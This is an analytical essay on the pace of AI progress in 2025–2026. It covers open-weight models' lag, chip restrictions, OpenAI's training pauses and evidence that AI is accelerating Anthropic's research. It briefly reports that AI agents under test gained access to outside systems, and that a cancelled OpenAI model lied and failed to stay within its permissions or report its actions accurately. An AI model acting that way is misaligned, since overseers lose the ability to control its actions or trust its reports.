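Open-weight models let us follow the gap over a longer period. Their developers publish the weights, the trained numbers inside the model, so anyone with enough chips can run it. Most of the leading open-weight models now come from China. Raschka counted back from the day each model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available proprietary model had matched or beaten its score.

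| Model | Developer | Weights released | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | Mid-2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon (US) | December 2026 | 175 |

These figures show no steady trend. They also measure the gap on the day of a release, when it is smallest. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no better open-weight model came out in between.

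Other measures give slightly longer lags. Epoch AI put the average at about three months in October 2025 and at four months from January 2026. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, compared the length of tasks that open and closed models can complete and found a lag of 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Barry found a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

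Followers seem to be catching up on some measures but not on others. In June 2026 Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a straight line to the gap on one popular index and found that it would reach zero around 3 December. He didn't take the date seriously, because the average gap across 18 separate tests had stayed almost flat at just under five months. Raschka happened to publish his comparison on 3 December, and he found the best open-weight model still three months behind, although he used a different index.

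Mozilla's figures lead to a similar forecast. The length of task that open models can handle doubled every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Dborin's example is one reason to be cautious about this forecast. Another is that Mozilla advocates for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

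Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that any single set of tests can mislead because each test belongs to a particular era of AI. They add that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. This is a big change for customers, but it could have happened without the lag shrinking. The closed models of early 2025 were also much less useful for such work, so a model a few months behind them was bound to be less useful too.

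Release dates can also understate the leaders' progress. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If the leaders start holding models back for longer, perhaps to make them safer, the measured lag will shrink even if the followers improve no faster.

A newcomer can therefore catch up quickly from far behind, but usually stays a few months behind the leaders. We would expect this if most catching up comes from copying. A follower close to the leaders has little left to copy and has to make its own discoveries, wait for their next release, or spend as much as they do.

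### Fewer chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the rules several times. The restrictions limit access to chips, while researchers, ideas and data remain available. DeepSeek, for example, trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 H800s. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the first version of the rules by slowing the connections between chips, and DeepSeek's engineers reorganised the training to work around this.

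Cleverness of this kind may have made up for some of the missing chips, but the remaining lag doesn't show how much. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods are worth another tenfold, Epoch AI's central estimates. Together, they are worth a 50-fold increase in compute each year. A developer with equally good methods but only a quarter of the leaders' compute would then be behind by

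log 4 / log 50 ≈ 0.35 years

That is slightly over four months, close to the lag that Epoch AI and Mozilla found. So a developer could have a quarter of the leaders' chips, be no more efficient than they are, and still seem to be keeping up. The lag would stay at four months if the developer's share of compute stayed the same. If the share halved every year, the lag would grow by about two months a year.

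The lags measured so far have not grown that much. Either the Chinese developers' share of compute has not fallen much, or better methods and copying have offset the fall. Some of these developers use chips that they bought before the restrictions or rent in other countries, so the restrictions may have cut their compute less than governments intended.

Amazon can buy any chip it likes, but Raschka found its open-weight model about three months behind Moonshot's. Having plenty of chips is evidently not enough to put a developer near the front. But nobody knows how close Moonshot or DeepSeek would be to the leaders without the restrictions, and they might well have caught up.

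If the restrictions ended, Chinese companies could close part of the gap as soon as they had bought and installed the chips. In that respect they would be returning to a trend that Nvidia and its other customers had kept going by developing better chips.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026, after AI agents it was testing gained access to outside systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, describes the first pause. For two weeks, OpenAI did no reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the post appeared.

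The second pause was shorter but broader. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September and resumed on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Some of the work was interrupted for longer than these dates suggest, because OpenAI had to move its experiments to more secure systems one by one. Many were still waiting in mid-August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) mentions "significant costs and delays" to research on the most advanced models.

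When OpenAI announced the first pause, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that new models would still arrive soon but that later releases would be affected (Liu 2026, *“Slamming on the brakes”, OpenAI suspends frontier model training for two weeks*). GPT-6 Astra came out in early September and took first place on Epoch AI's capabilities index with a score of 166, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). OpenAI was already testing Astra before the August announcement, so the model's success is weak evidence of how much time OpenAI lost to the pause.

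The next releases are a better test. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026). The company cancelled that model and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Customers therefore waited 17 to 47 days longer for a new Astra, depending on the planned October date. The two pauses add up to about 25 days, so the delay is consistent with OpenAI having resumed at its old rate.

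It is also consistent with other explanations. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model wasn't good enough at staying within its instructions and permissions, or at telling users what it had done. The company might have cancelled the model even without a pause in training. GPT-6.2 Astra may also be better than the October model would have been. If OpenAI had always planned to reach that level in December, GPT-6.2 Astra arrived early.

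A drop in OpenAI's position would be another sign of lost time. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points more than GPT-6 Astra and came second to Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also lead Epoch AI's index, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). OpenAI was still near the front, even though Google had released new models since the summer and Meta had been speeding up, according to the PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

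This doesn't show that OpenAI caught up, because a loss of three or four weeks is too small to change the order much. The comparison with Anthropic is also less useful because both leading companies had lost time. Anthropic had paused some of its training environments in the summer.

The changes that came with the pauses could matter more than the lost weeks. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without access to the live internet. It estimates that its new monitoring system adds 20% to the cost of the computing it monitors. Since OpenAI's compute has been quadrupling every year, a 20% increase in the cost of all its computing would equal about seven weeks of growth. The true figure is lower because the system monitors only part of the company's work, but the added cost lasts as long as the monitoring.

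OpenAI has also moved researchers to safety and alignment. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the time staff spent on this work rose by 77% between January and September, partly because of new hires, and rose faster after July. Researchers who moved may not go back to improving capabilities. Neither of Stein-Perlman's simple models allows for this, since in both the developer is otherwise unchanged after the pause.

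Outsiders also have to rely on the company's own explanation of why it stopped. Readers quoted in Liu's article suspected that AI companies might start using safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. If a company paused a run that was already in trouble, the pause would seem to cause a longer delay than it really did.

### Would a general pause end in a rush?

When one company pauses, the rest of the field keeps working. In September 2026, some AI company leaders began to argue for a wider slowdown. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for one across the industry. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hoped to gain an extra year or two.

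Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that a pause would backfire because governments would eventually lift the limits and AI would then advance dangerously fast. One critic agreed that this would happen if governments stopped AI development and later removed every limit at once, but said nobody was proposing that. According to the critic, supporters of a pause meant to use the time to agree on permanent rules. Belrose answered that a stopgap is temporary by definition, and that she didn't expect enough countries to agree on what should follow it.

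Their disagreement is mostly about politics. Stein-Perlman distinguishes two conditions for a rush. The restriction has to end suddenly or companies have to find a way around it, and progress has to be able to catch up. A limit on training compute might end suddenly because it expires, a court strikes it down, or a government becomes frightened of a foreign rival. He suggests that designers of a limit plan for its end, for example by raising it gradually.

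Suppose the largest training runs would normally grow fivefold a year, and a government freezes them for two years. The largest run is then 25 times smaller than it would have been. If the government removes the limit overnight and companies already have the chips, they can try to make the whole 25-fold jump in one run. If it instead raises the limit 25-fold a year, the largest runs return to their original trend after two more years. Either way they catch up completely, but the gradual increase gives people two years to study the models in between.

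Even if a pause ended suddenly, companies might not fully catch up, because they would have had no practice with training runs of intermediate size. A pause that works by making compute more expensive or by slowing the spread of ideas also wouldn't necessarily leave them with a stock of unused inputs.

The most detailed argument for a rush is about software. It appears in *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a forum post that adds up three sources of capability, all on a logarithmic scale:

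capability = log(investment) + log(hardware efficiency) + log(software efficiency)

Takeoff, an explosive phase of progress, begins when the combined contribution of spending, chips and software reaches a fixed level. If software research pauses while spending and chip progress continue, software makes up less of that total, so more software improvements remain to be found when takeoff begins. AI researchers would then find them quickly, making takeoff faster than it would have been without the pause.

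In an invented example of this effect, compute and software each normally improve by two doublings a year, takeoff begins after twelve doublings in total, and ten doublings of software remain.

| | No pause | Software stops for a year | Everything stops for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff begins | Year 3 | Year 3.5 | Year 4 |
| Doublings from compute | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Doublings from software | 6 | 5 | 6 |
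| Software doublings left at takeoff | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Stopping only software research for a year delays takeoff by just six months and leaves 25% more software to discover during takeoff, while stopping all inputs delays it by the full year and leaves the same amount to discover as not stopping. To delay takeoff by one or two years, developers would have to stop software research for two to four years, or all inputs for one to two.

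The forum post's own figures are much larger. In one calculation, tripling the growth rate of early spending raises the fastest rate of progress during takeoff from 24 to 52 tenfold increases a year. The author expected a software pause to have a similar effect but did not simulate one. Several of the post's parameters are arbitrary, including a hundredfold jump in the pace of progress when takeoff begins, and the author warns that the post took 33 hours to write and may be wrong in important ways. A commenter also objected that the post treats the room for extra spending as fixed, although worldwide spending on AI chips keeps increasing that room.

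A reader of Stein-Perlman's post pointed out that chips would also accumulate during a limit on training runs, because companies could keep buying them to run finished models. GPT-4 probably needed about 10,000 chips to train but can run on about eight. When the limit ended, companies could therefore run far more copies of any new system than they could have before.

How long the leading companies could delay AI progress by themselves depends on the followers. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all stopped, and the developers of open-weight models kept up their usual pace, those developers would reach the leaders' level about four months later and then move past it. The field as a whole would be delayed by about four months, however long the leaders waited. The delay would be longer if the followers slowed down because they had nothing new to copy, which is likely if copying explains most of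 their speed. But to be confident of a delay of a year or two, the leaders would need companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek to slow down as well.

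## Has AI as a whole sped up, and is AI's own research work the reason?

Chips and algorithms matter because of what they let AI systems do. Two measures of AI capabilities now go back far enough to show whether AI has been improving faster.

Epoch AI combines nearly 40 benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, into the Epoch Capabilities Index. No single test covers the whole period, because early models fail the hard ones and recent models get almost everything right on the easy ones. The index puts the tests on one scale by using the results of models that have taken several of them. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that. Scores for models from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the earlier rate is less certain than the later one.

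METR measures the length of the tasks that AI can do. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt them. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the 80% time horizon comes from the same curve of success against task length and is always much shorter.

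METR added longer tasks in January 2026. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, the new figures show horizons growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. This means they doubled about every three and a half months instead of every seven or eight. Epoch AI had found a smaller change in METR's data, a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

The time horizon is of limited use for measuring the most recent models. In 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but METR warns that measurements beyond 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

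Epoch AI's index can still measure models this capable, and it shows no further acceleration among released models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in early September 2026. That is about 15 points a year, the same rate as before. But the uncertainty in Gemini's score alone means the true rate could be from about 10 to 18 points a year.

### A single break in the trend

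If each improvement in AI had sped up the next, we would expect capability to follow a curve that keeps getting steeper. Epoch AI tested this on four measures of capability. It fitted several kinds of curve, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to data from 2023 onwards and checked how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures, and two separate straight lines predicted those best. That looks more like one change of pace than a feedback that keeps growing.

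However, with so few models, a gradual acceleration could be hard to tell from a sudden one. Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the index, acknowledge that their test for accelerations assumes a single breakpoint, whereas real accelerations may be more continuous.

Epoch AI thinks the change came from reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. The dates fit only roughly, because OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break in the index. Some models without this training were already improving at the faster rate.

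The agreement between the index and the time horizon is also weaker evidence than it seems. Both rely heavily on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and reinforcement learning works best on those tasks. If AI improved faster at them than at other work, both measures would overstate the acceleration in the same way.

Still, reasoning models are a good candidate for a one-time gain because, as Ord argued, companies could greatly increase reinforcement learning without adding much to total compute only while it used little compute. If a company spends 100 units of compute on pre-training and 1 on reinforcement learning, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 101 to 110 units, but two more tenfold increases raise it to 1,100.

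| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | – |
| 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning requires almost no extra compute, but the third requires more than everything before it. *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute.

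This resembles Christiano's argument about spending that can rise only once. If researchers had discovered reasoning models a year earlier, they would also have used up the cheap increases a year earlier. They would then have had to wait for chips, and part of the gain would have disappeared unless the better models brought in the money for those chips sooner.

An overall trend can also speed up when none of its parts do. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, and the total sped up as Anthropic became a bigger part of it. Similarly, the best score on an index can rise faster when a company that has always improved faster takes the lead.

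### When does AI research speed itself up?

People who expect AI to accelerate its own development often summarise the returns to research in one number, r. This is how many times the level of AI software doubles when total research effort to date doubles:

A = E^r

A is the efficiency of AI software and E is all the research effort so far, both starting at 1. If r is 2, doubling the cumulative effort makes software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, quadrupling it makes software only twice as efficient. In Jones's equation, r is λ/β, so it is high when researchers rarely duplicate each other's work and new ideas stay easy to find.

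With a fixed number of human researchers, progress slows whatever the value of r, because each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last. But suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research, so each doubling takes

2^(1/r) / 2

times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the next four depend heavily on r.

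| r | Months for each of the first five doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 2.8 years |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5, 7.6 | 4 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 12, 16, 22, 29, 39 | 9.9 years |

Progress accelerates without outside help if the value is above 1, and fades if it is below 1, even though AI keeps working on itself. Near 1, the change is so slow that it would take several doublings to notice.

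Estimates fall on both sides of 1. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho examined several kinds of software in 2024, including computer vision and a chess program, but their results were too uncertain to show whether the value is above or below 1. Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, later used a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At the bottom of that range, each doubling would take almost three times as long as the one before, and at the top, about 0.6 times as long.

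Researchers rarely record how much effort an improvement took. One exception is the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. They had made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements, according to The Decoder. METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of work, most of it on ideas that failed. At that rate, the whole 33-fold gain took about 5,600 hours, or almost three years of one person's working time. METR calls its estimate very uncertain, and an average can't show whether later gains were harder to find than early ones, which is what r depends on.

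METR also gave six AI models the same job, starting from the 78th record, with up to $10,000 to spend, but the models made only small contributions. People paid $150 an hour could have gained about 4% for that money, if the average price still applied.

### Can AI researchers manage without more chips?

The table assumes that twice as many AI researchers get twice as much done on the same chips. But AI research consists largely of experiments, and experiments use chips too. Suppose doubling the amount of AI research labour, with compute for experiments fixed, speeds up research by a factor of 2^s. Progress then accelerates by itself only if

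r × s > 1

If r is 1.2, s has to be above 0.83. If s were 0.5, each doubling would take 26% longer than the last.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) used figures on staff and research compute at four AI companies to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which measures how well one can replace the other. If it is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, fixed compute eventually limits progress however many AI researchers there are. Their main estimate was about 2.6, but it fell to roughly zero when they measured compute by the number of experiments it could run at the size of the leading models.

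The dispute therefore depends on how large an experiment has to be. Better software lets researchers run more tests on the same chips if they can test ideas on small models. But if they have to test ideas at full size, the tests need more computing power with each generation of models, and the supply of chips limits software progress. The history of the transformer suggests that the largest improvements show their full value only at large scale, which favours the more pessimistic estimate. However, AI systems might be better than human researchers at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

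In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Whitfill and eight other economists judged that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves, though they were getting stronger. A loop that can't sustain itself can still speed up progress considerably while human researchers and new chips keep it going.

### Twice as fast at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research comes from one company, Anthropic. METR staff reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its employees between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer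 to 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence of a speedup is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had been rising faster since October 2025. Other calculations give different results.

| Estimate | Pace compared with earlier |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, on releasing Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, on releasing Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
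| METR, with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible reasons why METR's figure is lower when it includes other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

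Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 because it includes models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic finished training these three models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If these models are left out, one could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. Anthropic calculated that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead. The later Claude Opus 4.7 was back near the trend.

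So the steady progress of released models doesn't contradict METR. Anthropic's best models were not yet public, and a company that was behind when it sped up can improve twice as fast as before without raising the best public results much. But this also means that the evidence for a recent acceleration comes from only one company and about a year of data.

METR had thought a large acceleration unlikely, because research gets harder and depends on growing compute. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog essay on METR's findings, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its successors.) Forecasts from people who expected less deserve some weight, because those people were not looking to confirm a fast takeoff.

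### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. If the pace had doubled from 1 to 2, for example, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase and everything else for 0.2. METR is confident that training compute was not growing faster than before. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025.

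Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that explaining what drives the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say how much. His reason for the redactions is plausible, and it implies that Anthropic thinks the methods would work at other companies.

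Anthropic's staff give much higher figures. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. People are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a METR trial in early 2025, 16 experienced software developers did 246 tasks and could use AI only on a randomly chosen subset. They took 19% longer when they could use it, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

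The tools have improved a great deal since then. METR (2026) collected new data on developers, but some of them held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which made the results hard to interpret. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers and asked how much more value they created with AI, not just how much faster they worked. The two can differ a lot. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a data display in an hour instead of a week, but nobody would have spent a week on it.

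Even an accurate 12 could be consistent with a company that moves only twice as fast. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole takes half as long:

0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.5

The remaining 45% might be training runs, large experiments and decisions that have to wait for their results. Further improvement in the AI would then add little, since even doing the 55% instantly would raise the overall speed to only about 2.2 times the original. The overall speed could rise much further only if AI also took over or shortened the other tasks.

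By Anthropic's count, Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If that 26% took no time and nothing else changed, research would be 1.35 times as fast. If METR's figures are right, most of the acceleration must therefore come from AI helping people with work that they still lead. Staff also told METR that AI mainly assisted them and could not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

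### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that the figure still implies a large effect, though some of his colleagues disagree. He calculated that if a line of code is worth as much as before, standard economic models all imply that Anthropic's researchers have become more than twice as productive.

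The size of the effect depends on how heavily research relies on code. If research output rises with the amount of code to the power of one third, eight times the code doubles the output. If the power is one fifth, output rises by only about 50%. Neither estimate holds if AI writes longer programs to do the same job, or code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered an earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain. Taken literally, this would mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI in exchange for having all its technical employees think, write and hold meetings four times as fast. Redwood Research thought this very unlikely, but would have expected powerful AI much sooner if it were true. The comparison is useful because it counts everything a researcher does, including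 the parts that AI barely helps with.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help people pick apples but can reach only the low branches. Suppose a company gets a robot that can reach a third of the apples. The harvest speeds up until those are gone, and then people are left with the high branches, where picking is slower. The speedup lasts only if new apples keep growing on the low branches or a taller robot arrives before the low apples run out.

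On this view, Anthropic's progress over the last year could be a large one-time gain from easy improvements, or the start of a series of AI systems that can each find harder improvements than the last. It isn't yet possible to tell which from the company's index. METR found no sign that algorithms, chips or data would become serious bottlenecks in the following twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it has little confidence in the latest one.

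### Has Anthropic passed its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The company reaches it when progress is, or soon will be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic described the effect as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said it was plausible that the company had exceeded the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators.

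Given this uncertainty, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to be informative about the pace of progress, but it affects what the policy requires Anthropic to do. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already passed the company's early-warning threshold in July. METR's earlier review of Anthropic's February report (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because its staff survey was small and poorly framed.

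Cotra believes Anthropic has now crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). She works at METR but was not part of the investigation. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The company has reasons both to overstate and to understate the figure, because a high one may impress investors but also triggers stricter safeguards.

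Cotra also writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A simple calculation shows how that could happen. Anthropic made two years of normal progress in the last twelve months. If the next two years' worth takes six months, the following two take three months, and so on, the times add up to

6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months

But this assumes the time keeps halving. If the pace stays at twice the old rate, each further two years' worth of progress takes twelve months. Both paths are consistent with a single change of slope in October 2025. If the time does keep halving, Anthropic should be improving at about four times its old rate within six months, which is fast enough to see even on an imprecise index.

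### A faster loop and an earlier gain

When AI does more of the research, later progress is faster. But if the pace depends only on how good AI already is, reaching one level of capability a month sooner means reaching every later level just one month sooner, whether r is 0.7 or 2.

METR's 80% therefore affects both the forecast and how much of an early gain lasts. Suppose a discovery put Anthropic a month ahead in October 2025, and its pace then doubled over the following year. If AI's own capability caused the whole increase, the gain would still be a month in October 2026. If outside inputs caused all of it, Anthropic would by then do a month's work at the old pace in half a month, so the gain would have shrunk to about 15 days. On METR's split, outside inputs would have raised the pace by a factor of 1.2, and the gain would be about 25 days.

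The true figure is lower if some of the growth in chips that supported Anthropic's earlier, steady pace had nothing to do with AI's success. It could be higher for an advance in coding. AI mostly helps Anthropic's researchers with code and experiments, so such an advance could have helped research more than it raised general capability.
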